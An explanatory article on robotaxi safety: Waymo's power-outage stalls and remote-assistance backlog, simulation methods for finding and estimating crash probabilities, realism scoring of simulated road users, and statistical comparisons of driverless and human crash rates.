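At first, nobody outside Waymo knew why the cars had stopped. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the mobile network had failed and cut the cars off from their assistants. Waymo has since blamed the backlog of requests. The timing supports this because the cars had coped with dark signals for hours before requests jumped at about 5 p.m. But the backlog can't explain every obstruction, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours earlier.

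Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Mary Cummings said the event was not too unusual to plan for, since "California loses power all the time" (quoted in Axios).

Waymo first declined to tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it released the figures above. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, points out that some data is still missing, including the number of confirmation requests, how long the replies took and how many cars waited at dark junctions. Without this data, outsiders can't check how much of the obstruction the backlog caused.

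### When requests arrive faster than answers

A small change in the number of requests can cause a very long wait. Suppose remote assistants can clear 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute at random moments, a short queue forms now and then, and the average time from request to answer is

1 ÷ (20 − 15) = 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds.

This standard formula treats the team as one very fast worker. At 19 requests a minute, the average is already a minute. At 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute and reaches 600 after an hour, so a car that joins it then waits half an hour. If arrivals fall back to 15, the queue shrinks by 5 a minute and takes two more hours to clear.

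A car waiting for an answer can also create more requests, because it blocks the car behind it, whose software may then send a request too. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting requests make delays grow beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. Photographs from that Saturday show some robotaxis blocking others, so he argues that clearing the jam might require freeing certain cars first. Assistants who answer requests in order of arrival may spend time on the fifth car in a line, even though it can't move until the first car does.

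In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all 829 cars in the outage area had sent a request at once, each of 70 assistants would have had about 12 to answer. At 30 seconds each, the last car would have waited six minutes, assuming no car in any other city needed help. Waymo hasn't said how many assistants were working on 20 December.

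A company can hire more assistants or reduce the number of questions. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available. That limits new requests, but assistants must still answer those from cars already on the street. Waymo has an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark signals. It can also tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to its product director Chinmay Jain (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

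The outage notice should work better than extra staff because it removes most of the cars' requests to staff. But it also makes a car more likely to drive on when it should stop. Some lights in a blacked-out district may still work, and police officers may be directing traffic at others, as they did on 20 December. A car that no longer checks with staff has to recognise these exceptions by itself. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance repeats social-media reports that some Waymo cars drove through dark junctions without stopping that evening, though nobody seems to have verified them.

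### Many cars stopped by one cause

Companies and regulators usually express reliability as a rate per car, per trip or per mile. Such a rate doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all together. For example, two fleets of 800 cars could have the same rate, with each car stuck for one hour in every 1,000. In the first fleet, the cars get stuck independently. On average, fewer than one is stuck at any moment, and an hour with ten or more stuck cars would occur about once in 8,000 years, so one tow truck could look after the fleet. In the second, a shared cause stops all 800 cars in the same hour, roughly every six weeks, which would regularly block a city.

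Real fleets fall somewhere in between. Waymo's cars share their software, the 70 people who respond to their requests for help and, in each city, the power supply and mobile networks. The software release that led cars to pass stopped school buses was a similar shared cause. Fog or ice can also affect many human drivers at once, but those drivers don't all have to wait for help from the same small group of people.

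Shared failures are also hard to discover with a small fleet. If 20 cars request help with dark signals at once, the assistants can easily handle it, but the same rule overwhelms them when several hundred cars follow it. SFMTA therefore wants companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, rehearse them with the city, and disclose where cars stop and for how long. There was an earlier sign of trouble on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during another emergency and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response.

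### Blocked emergency vehicles

Stopped cars take up emergency crews' time. On 20 December, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call took 53 minutes. Dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day, most of them unrelated to driverless cars.

SFMTA found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. Seven involved blocked public transport, including one vehicle that was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency considers its figures too low, because staff had more urgent things to do than file reports. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, but the city recorded at least four such incidents. City officials admit that they can't fully separate the effects of stranded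 cars from those of the outage. The filing doesn't record what happened to the patient who was waiting for the ambulance.

Firefighters can need several attempts to move a driverless car. They first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away. Firefighters can't do this if the car has no steering wheel, as in Tesla's Cybercab, and may then have to wait for a tow truck.

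Such obstruction also happens without a power cut. In early March 2026, a Waymo car blocked a street that first responders were trying to use during a mass shooting in Austin, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* says that a police officer had to leave the scene to move the stalled car, and mentions at least six similar interventions without giving dates or places. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither explains why the car stopped. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that San Francisco officials documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and impeding traffic in the months before the state approved Waymo's commercial service there in August 2023.

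### What the companies told the Senate inquiry

The most useful number for judging remote assistance is how often cars request it. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies refused to give Markey this number. Waymo says only that requests per mile have fallen. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, but these percentages don't show how many interactions there were.

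The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey emphasises latency, the time a signal takes to travel between a car and its remote assistant. Typical one-way figures range from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 for signals from Motional's cars. Waymo reports 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for the Philippines, where about half of its assistants work. Research cited by the inquiry suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla gave no latency figure, but a car moving at its limit of 10 miles per hour covers 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

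An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a car is stationary and waiting for advice. The inquiry also criticises Waymo for using assistants without US driving licences, since assistants in the Philippines need only a local licence. The concern is reasonable, although an assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the school bus.

Staffing for busy periods probably matters more than where the assistants work. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, reviewed Waymo's programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance, but the backlog still occurred that December. Waymo told Markey that the average time between a request and the advice is "a matter of seconds", but gave no figure for its busiest hour. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to say at the San Francisco hearing in March when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

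## Searching for failures in simulation

Waymo discovered the school-bus defect and the backlog of requests only after they had caused trouble on public streets. In a simulator, developers can look for such failures before release without putting anyone at risk. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes the common practice of keeping a set of difficult scenes that the car must get through after every update. Such a set covers only failures somebody has already thought of, so researchers have written programs that search for others.

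### One crossing, three tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides the search into three tasks. Falsification looks for any failure, most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable one, and failure probability estimation works out how often the system fails.

Before searching for failures, an engineer has to define the system, the disturbances and the failure condition. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) defines them for a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The system is the driving program, a short set of equations that treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to stay behind. The disturbances are six numbers per pedestrian at every time step. Two set the pedestrian's forward and sideways acceleration, and four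 add errors to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The failure condition is that the car hits a pedestrian.

A run of 100 time steps with one pedestrian therefore has 600 disturbances. Nothing else in the simulator is random, so the same 600 numbers always produce the same run. We call the whole list x and its probability in normal traffic p(x). Falsification searches for any x that leads to a crash. Most-likely-failure analysis searches for the one with the largest p(x), and failure probability estimation adds up p(x) over all of them.

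Falsification is of limited use for testing cars in cities. Anthony Corso, quoted in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), says that "you can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash". For example, a pedestrian can run into the side of a stopped car. Seven of the nine testing tools available at the time of his survey offered only falsification. Of the other two, one searched for the most likely failure and the other estimated the probability of failure.

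### Training an adversary to cause likely crashes

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure by training a program, called the adversary, against the driving software. The adversary uses reinforcement learning to learn which disturbances to choose. It needs access to the simulator but not to the internals of the driving software. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrates the method on a system that prevents aircraft collisions.

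In Koren and colleagues' version, the adversary receives

- −log(1 + M) at each time step, where M measures how unusual the disturbance is,
- 0 when the car hits the pedestrian, and
- −10,000 − 1,000 × the remaining distance if the run ends without a crash.

The last penalty is so large that any crash scores better than none, and its distance term makes near misses score better than wide ones early in training. Among crashes, the penalties at each step make those that require few unusual events score better.

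In the most useful result, the pedestrian started 4 metres from the middle of the car's lane. She hardly had to change her speed or direction for the car to hit her, and the adversary's total penalty was only 1.7. The driving program ignored people until they were in the road, which left too little time to brake. Koren and colleagues suggest that it should also monitor the area beyond the kerb. When the pedestrian started 2 metres from the middle of the lane, the adversary had to make her turn towards the car, for a penalty of 62. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for that crash and say it doesn't show the car's designers what to improve.

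*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) dealt with this by changing the failure condition. A crash counted only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for more than a set share of the time steps. Under the original condition, the adversary had mostly found crashes in which the car was not at fault, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of the moving car. In most of the crashes found under the new condition, the car behaved improperly more than a quarter of the time. In one, sensor errors kept it from stopping at all for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it. The team also gave the adversary a bonus for crashes unlike those it had already found, because otherwise it tends to keep finding similar ones.

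Engineers can also avoid absurd crashes by restricting what the simulated people may do. Corso and colleagues' survey mentions a method that penalises adversarial drivers for breaking traffic laws. If engineers applied the same restriction to pedestrians, the search would miss crashes involving people who cross away from a crosswalk, as Elaine Herzberg did in Tempe.

Lee also describes a differential version, which looks for situations where one system fails and another does not. A company could use it to compare two releases of its software. For Waymo's August 2025 release, it might have found scenes in which only the new version drove past a stopped school bus. That would have required someone to think of adding school buses with working stop arms to the simulator.

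### Why plain sampling takes 100 million runs

A company may also want to know how often its car would hit a pedestrian at the crossing. The simplest way to estimate this is to draw disturbances at the rate they occur in normal traffic, run the simulation N times and divide the number of crashes by N. If the true probability is P, the standard error as a fraction of P is about

1 ÷ √(P × N).

Estimating the crash probability P with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, and the expected number of crashes in N runs is P × N. If P is one in a million, that means 100 million runs. Halving the error to 5% would take 400 million.

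At 20 seconds a run, 100 million runs add up to 63 years of driving. GIGAFLOW, the self-play simulator described earlier, can simulate that much in under two hours because its road users are simple shapes on a map. A simulator that renders camera images for the car may run no faster than real time.

### Making crashes common and correcting for it

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs because it makes dangerous disturbances common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws each run from a different distribution q(x), called the proposal, and gives it the weight p(x) ÷ q(x). The estimate is

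P ≈ (1 ÷ N) × the sum of the weights of all runs that crash.

Suppose the car hits the pedestrian only if she steps out late and the sensors also miss her for a second. Each event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and they are independent, so P is one in a million. The tester makes each event happen in half of the runs. About a quarter of the runs then end in a crash, and each crash has a weight of

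(0.001 ÷ 0.5) × (0.001 ÷ 0.5) = 0.000004.

If 250 of 1,000 runs crash, the estimate is 250 × 0.000004 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million, which is correct. About 300 runs are enough for a 10% standard error.

The method underestimates the probability of a crash if the proposal leaves out a kind of crash. Suppose the car also hits pedestrians who turn back halfway across, with a probability of three in a million, so that the true total is four in a million. If no pedestrians turn back under the proposal, the estimate stays at about one in a million however many runs the tester adds. Repeating the test gives nearly the same wrong answer each time, which makes the estimate look reliable.

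A proposal that includes such crashes but makes them too rare is also unreliable, because its estimates are correct on average over many tests but badly wrong in almost any single test. If the crashes occur once in 100,000 runs, each has a weight of 0.3. About 99 in 100 tests of 1,000 runs contain none of them and give an estimate near one in a million. The remaining test gives about 300 in a million.

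*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses a balancing pendulum that can fall to the left or right to show the first problem. An older technique, the cross-entropy method, settled on a proposal that pushed the pendulum in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average but varied by only about five percentage points between trials, so they would have looked reliable to anyone who judged them by their consistency.

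### Two ways to find a better proposal

The ideal proposal produces only crashes, each as often as its share of all real crashes. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer show how to build it one time step at a time, by giving each disturbance the probability

usual probability × chance of a crash afterwards ÷ chance of a crash now.

For example, if another driver speeds up 1% of the time, and doing so raises the chance of a crash from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the ideal proposal makes her speed up half the time. Finding this proposal requires knowing the chance of a crash from every state, which is what the tester is trying to find out. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer calculated it by working backwards from crashes. Their simulation allowed 900 states for each vehicle, which makes 810,000 for a pair and about 600 trillion for five. They therefore solved larger scenes in pairs and trained a network to combine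 the results.

Delecki and colleagues avoid listing the states by training neural networks to choose each disturbance according to the current state, such as where the pedestrian is and how fast the car is moving. The program simulates a batch of runs, gives more weight to those that come close to failing, adjusts the proposal to make such runs more likely and repeats. It uses a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that mainly penalises leaving out failures that occur, so the proposal is less likely to settle on one kind of crash.

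They tested the method on a pedestrian crossing modelled on Koren and colleagues'. The true failure probability was about 59 in a million, estimated from 10 million plain runs. Each trial had 50,000 runs, in which plain sampling would produce about three crashes.

| Method | Average bias (%) | Average size of error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | +15 | 28 |
| Cross-entropy method | −22 | 22 |
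| Proposal trained by reinforcement learning | −26 | 41 |
| State-dependent proposal | −2 | 9 |

Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, plain sampling would need roughly ten times as many runs to cut its error from 28% to 9%. That saving is useful but modest, and the figures come from only ten trials of each method.

When a few numbers describe the whole test, Bayesian safety validation can save more. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a cheap statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results of the runs so far. At the crossing, the two numbers might be the car's distance when the pedestrian steps out and her walking speed. For every combination, the surrogate gives a predicted chance of failure and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. The program then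 picks new runs in three ways:

1. Where the surrogate is most uncertain, with a preference for situations that are likely in practice.
2. Along the predicted boundary between failing and passing.
3. Inside the predicted failure region, in proportion to how likely each situation is.

After enough runs, the program estimates the failure probability by importance sampling on the surrogate, which takes almost no computation. Moss and colleagues report more accurate estimates with "orders of magnitude fewer samples". They applied the method to a neural network that looks for runways in camera images. The two numbers were the aircraft's distance from the runway and its angle of approach. The method also supplements the US aviation regulator's certification process for the machine-learning parts of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

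The surrogate relies on similar situations having similar outcomes, so it can miss a small, isolated failure region. The time needed to fit it also grows with the cube of the number of runs. With 600 disturbances instead of two, there would be far too many combinations to cover.

### Virtual traffic around a real car

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan, 2023) applied importance sampling to entire traffic scenes. The simulation started with drivers who behave like those in recordings of ordinary traffic. A neural network then learned when one of them should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, and with what probability, while the others continued to drive naturally.

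Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at such tasks because uneventful moments far outnumber the few that matter for safety, a problem called the curse of rarity. The team removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. In an experiment that simply rewarded the network for causing crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

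Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the test traffic as in the natural traffic. After weighting, the estimated crash rate, mix of crash types and impact speeds matched those in the natural traffic. A version that collected its training data with its latest proposal underestimated the crash rate, even though it caused more and more crashes during training.

The team also tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two tracks in Michigan. The software received virtual vehicles as if they were real, so collisions with them did no damage. The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

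| Test | Runs in natural traffic | Runs in adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 |

The reduction in testing ranges from about 900-fold on the 25-kilometre highway to well over 100,000-fold on the tracks. The figures for natural traffic on the tracks are calculated, since nobody drove the 25 million runs. The method reproduces the crash rate in the simulated natural traffic, which matches the rate on a real road only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones. Feng and colleagues mainly varied the surrounding vehicles and the road layout, and left weather and other conditions for later work.

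### Simulated people have to break rules realistically

All these methods depend on p(x), which has to describe how people walk and drive, including how often they ignore the rules. The pedestrian in Koren and colleagues' test tends to keep walking in a straight line, and her random changes of speed don't depend on what the car does, so she never waves the car on or hesitates because it is coming too fast.

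Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer had no traffic data for their simulated left turn, so they chose the probabilities by hand. At every step of 0.18 seconds, another driver had a 1% chance of speeding up moderately, regardless of the previous step. The chance of doing so for five steps in a row, or about a second, was therefore one in 10 billion. Real drivers who speed up to close a gap usually keep accelerating for at least that long, so the model gives a common behavior a probability close to zero.

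Errors of this kind carry over directly into the estimate. Suppose a car overlooks one pedestrian in 10,000 and hits her unless she waits for it to pass. If 1% of pedestrians on a simulated street don't wait, the probability of a crash is one in a million per encounter. On a street where 20% walk out because they expect cars to stop, the probability is 20 times as high with the same car and software. More runs of the simulation would make the estimate for the first street more precise, but it still wouldn't apply to the second.

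Neither of the two simplest kinds of simulated road user solves this problem. Road users replayed from recordings don't react to the planner, so they seem far more aggressive than real people. Those that follow hand-written rules are too accommodating, according to *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023). A planner that cuts in too sharply may look safe if the simulated drivers always brake for it.

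### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

Montali and colleagues at Waymo set up the challenge as a public contest to build better simulated road users. Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic, with up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. The simulated road users must react to the latest situation ten times a second.

The score measures how well the 32 versions cover what really happened. To score a pedestrian's speed, the scoring program sorts all her simulated speeds into a histogram and finds the bin that contains her real speed at each moment. If a quarter of the simulated speeds fall into that bin, the moment scores 0.25. The program averages over time, does the same for eight other measures and combines the results into a number between 0 and 1. The measures cover speed and turning, distance to other road users, time to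 collision, collisions, and position relative to the edge of the road. Collisions and leaving the road counted double in 2023.

| Simulated road users (2023) | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.155 |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.287 |
| Best entry, MVTE | 0.645 |
| Exact copy of the recording | 0.722 |

Even an exact copy scores below 1, because the histogram pools speeds from all eight seconds. If the pedestrian stands still for half the time and then walks, neither speed can get the full score. Waymo revises the measures and weights every year, so these numbers aren't comparable with later ones.

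### What the realism score misses

Simulated people can score highly for realism and still drive or walk unsafely. In Cornelisse and colleagues' experiments with self-play and a little human data, the imitation model SMART scored highest for realism, at 0.755, although it collided more often than their own policies, which scored about 0.725. Avoiding collisions can even lower the score. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites an analysis in which road users who collided exactly as often as in the recordings would score 0.82, while otherwise identical ones who never collided or left the road would score 0.72. Simulated people should sometimes crash, because real people do, but many of the collisions in Waymo's recordings are probably labelling errors.

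The lack of rare events is a bigger problem for finding failures. Montali and colleagues note that the recordings contain few of them and that several entrants designed their models to avoid collisions. This leaves out the distracted drivers a car will certainly meet. Under the original rules, nobody new could appear after the simulation started, so no child could run out from behind a parked van.

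Some conventions hardly affect the score. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition added a measure for running red lights, but with a weight of only 0.05. A model whose drivers ignored every red light would lose about as many points as one that got turning speeds completely wrong. No separate measure covers giving way at a crosswalk or taking turns at a four-way stop.

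The score also compares the simulated people's behaviour only with how real people responded to the car in the recording, so it doesn't measure how well the simulated people respond to a car that drives differently. Entrants also supplied the simulated Waymo car's driving policy. Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries with policies that the entrants don't control, which would at least show how the simulated people respond to an unfamiliar car.

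Recent studies add other measures. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) reports how often any simulated road user collides, leaves the road or runs a red light, alongside the realism score. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, lists a separate rate for collisions that don't involve the car being tested. That rate can reveal traffic that is impossible for reasons unrelated to the car.

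### Learned worlds as test generators

A learned world model is a network that predicts what a car will observe next from what it has observed so far. The entries in the Waymo challenge are simple world models that predict the positions of objects. Others produce images, such as OpenLongTail's synthetic camera footage. Developers can use either kind to create situations that nobody has recorded.

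*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* describes OMEGA, a generator that turns random noise into traffic scenes and steers them away from collisions and off-road driving. Its developers judge it mainly by the share of scenes that are physically plausible, and use the Waymo score as a supplement. This steering removes cars that drive through each other, but it may also remove the bad driving that a test should include.

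*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests planners in simulated traffic that researchers can make more aggressive or more cautious. Aggressive drivers go faster and overtake more often. The researchers don't require the simulated drivers to behave perfectly, since a robust planner should also cope with unexpected behaviour. A planner that does well only among cautious drivers probably depends on them to make room, much as the Tartu policy depended on its copies. To turn the results into a crash rate for a given city, researchers would still need to find out how many drivers of each kind it has.

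A search inside a learned simulator can also exploit the simulator's errors. If the simulator sometimes makes a pedestrian jump a metre sideways, an adversary will learn to trigger the jump because it is an easy way to cause crashes. Engineers therefore have to review the crashes the adversary finds before changing the car's software.

### Writing down misconduct without a crash

A failure condition can include near misses. Aviation engineers count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically. Corso, Du and colleagues counted it as a failure if a car came within half a metre of a pedestrian. The adversary most often met this condition by waiting until the car had stopped well before the crosswalk and then walking the pedestrian up to the car. This counted as a failure because the condition measured only distance, not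 who was at fault.

Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events, can express more. Take the self-driving car that stopped for a family at the kerb and moved off as they stepped into the road. A rule against this might read:

always: if the car has stopped for a pedestrian and she steps into the road, it stays still until she has left its path.

A program can check the rule once an engineer puts numbers in it. "Still" could mean slower than 0.1 metres per second. A car that creeps forward at 0.5 then breaks the rule by 0.4, and one that creeps at 0.2 breaks it by 0.1. This margin is called robustness, and it is negative when the rule is broken. The adversary can look for disturbances that reduce it, just as it looks for smaller distances before a crash.

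"Stopped for a pedestrian" is harder to define because the car may have stopped for a parked van while a pedestrian was nearby. An engineer could require the pedestrian to be within 5 metres and facing the road, but no fixed distance will match what every pedestrian understands by a stop.

Some misconduct shows up only in how people respond, for example when a pedestrian has to jump back. A simulator can help detect it by running the same scene with and without the car. The failure condition might be that the car delays the pedestrian by more than three seconds or makes her change direction sharply. The result depends on how realistically the simulated pedestrian reacts. If she walks on calmly while a car brushes past her, the test will miss behavior that would have frightened a real person.

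A car that never moves would satisfy all these rules, so the failure conditions must also include a lack of progress. One example in Corso and colleagues' survey requires a vehicle to get within 10 feet of its destination in the next 100 seconds.

### Proof instead of search

Even if a search finds no failure, a longer one might. Formal verification aims to prove that no failure exists. The proof uses a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and has to cover every possible course of events. Corso and colleagues explain that this becomes impractical for large systems. Researchers have verified small neural networks by analysing their weights, but networks with millions of weights are generally too large, and Waymo's largest published forecasting model has 118 million. One alternative is to limit the proof to a small hand-written check on the network's plans, such as the RSS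 following distance.

The proof also needs a model of other people. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres from the car's path. If the model allows her to start running at 4 metres per second at any moment, she can be in front of the car half a second later. A car that takes half a second to respond has not begun to brake by then, so no braking rule can guarantee that the car will miss her. If the model assumes that she stays where she is until the car has passed, the proof is easy but doesn't apply to anyone who steps out.

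Search can be combined with proof. Feng and colleagues suggest using formal methods to calculate every position that road users could reach, and so identify the critical moments to train their adversary on. A developer could also prove that the car stops in time for anyone walking at up to 2 metres per second, then use sampling to estimate how often people move faster. That estimate would need recordings of pedestrians around driverless cars, because people may behave differently around cars that have a driver.

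## What the crash record of driverless cars can prove

The accuracy of an estimate from simulation is limited by how realistically the simulated people behave. Waymo's cars have now driven far enough among real people on public streets for researchers to compare the cars' crashes with those of human drivers. But the worst crashes are so rare that even a large fleet has only a handful. The result also depends on which crashes the researchers count and which human drivers they choose for comparison.

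### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash. If its true rate is r fatal crashes per mile, and crashes happen independently of each other, the chance of having had none so far is

e^(−rn).

If a fleet has fatal crashes independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls below 5% once rn exceeds ln 20, or about 3. A fleet that has driven n miles without a fatal crash can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For a company with 30 million miles and no fatal crashes, that limit is 10 per 100 million miles, nine times the American average.

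In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the figure they started from, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet without a single death would need

3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. The distance has hardly changed since. NHTSA (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024, which gives 273 million miles. Its estimate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026 would raise the distance to 303 million, while the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a separate estimate of 1.12, which would lower it to 268 million.

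The calculation assumes that the car and its use stay the same throughout. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025), in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends the conclusion under that assumption. Anyone whose only evidence is accident-free distance has to wait a long time before claiming an acceptable level of safety.

### Why showing an improvement takes longer

A fleet also needs luck to pass this test. If it is exactly as safe as the average driver, it has a 5% chance of covering 273 million miles without a death. If its death rate is half the average, the chance is still only 22%. Most fleets that are moderately safer than human drivers would have a death within that distance, and would then need many more miles to show that they are safer.

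Suppose a fleet has 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Over a distance in which people would cause 80 deaths, it would have about 64. Chance alone moves a count of 64 up or down by about its square root, 8, so the gap of 16 is two standard deviations, just enough to detect. At 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, 80 deaths correspond to 7.3 billion miles. Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week when its total stood at 170 million. At 4 million a week, covering that distance would take 35 years. Kalra and Paddock estimated that tests based on deaths and injuries would need hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

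Common crashes and large differences need much less driving. If one group has had a crashes and another b, the 95% interval for the ratio of their rates runs from the measured ratio divided by k to the ratio multiplied by k, where

k = e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)).

With 64 robotaxi crashes and 900,000 human ones, k is about 1.28. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of robotaxi crashes, so more data on human drivers would barely help. A comparison of two robotaxi companies with 64 crashes each would be less precise, with k at 1.41. The formula is an approximation that fails for very small counts, so the intervals below that are based on only a few crashes were calculated with an exact method.

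### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo's comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and counts its own crashes regardless of fault. The counts in the table come from its published totals, percentages and crash types. The intervals reflect only the chance variation in Waymo's count and treat the estimate for human drivers as exact.

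| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury in a crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but average drivers would almost never have so few over that distance. The city figures imply that two happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. An edition of the page between those for December 2025 and June 2026 reported a 94% reduction, or 47 fewer serious crashes, which also implies three. The reduction evidently grew to 95% because the cars drove further without another recorded serious crash.

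The count of serious crashes could still rise. Waymo classes a crash as serious only after getting the police report, and marks the case "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. One more serious crash would lower the reduction to 93%, and two more to 91%.

Waymo's page also reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes, meaning it had none, for three of the five areas. In Los Angeles this is evidence of a lower rate, because human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance. In the Atlanta area human drivers would have had only about two in 8.6 million miles, so by the rule of three Waymo's true rate there could be about 60% higher than theirs.

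### An insurance institute counts the crashes again

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison as a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The comparison starts from the crash reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Companies must file a report if the automation was in use within 30 seconds of a crash. Until June 2025 the order covered minor contact that a human driver would not report. One filing describes a car scraping its underside as it entered a parking lot.

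To make the two sides comparable, the researchers first removed duplicates from 1,692 records dated July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, leaving 736. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They counted "maybe" as yes, which makes the driverless cars look worse, and ended up with 159 crashes. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these crashes, including 64 with no driver in the car.

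As a check, the team looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 68% of the crashes it had judged reportable, 42% of those it had judged possibly reportable and 16% of the rest.

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo per million miles | Humans per million miles | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
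| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| Austin | 0.56 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | −87% to +274% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −75% to −60% |

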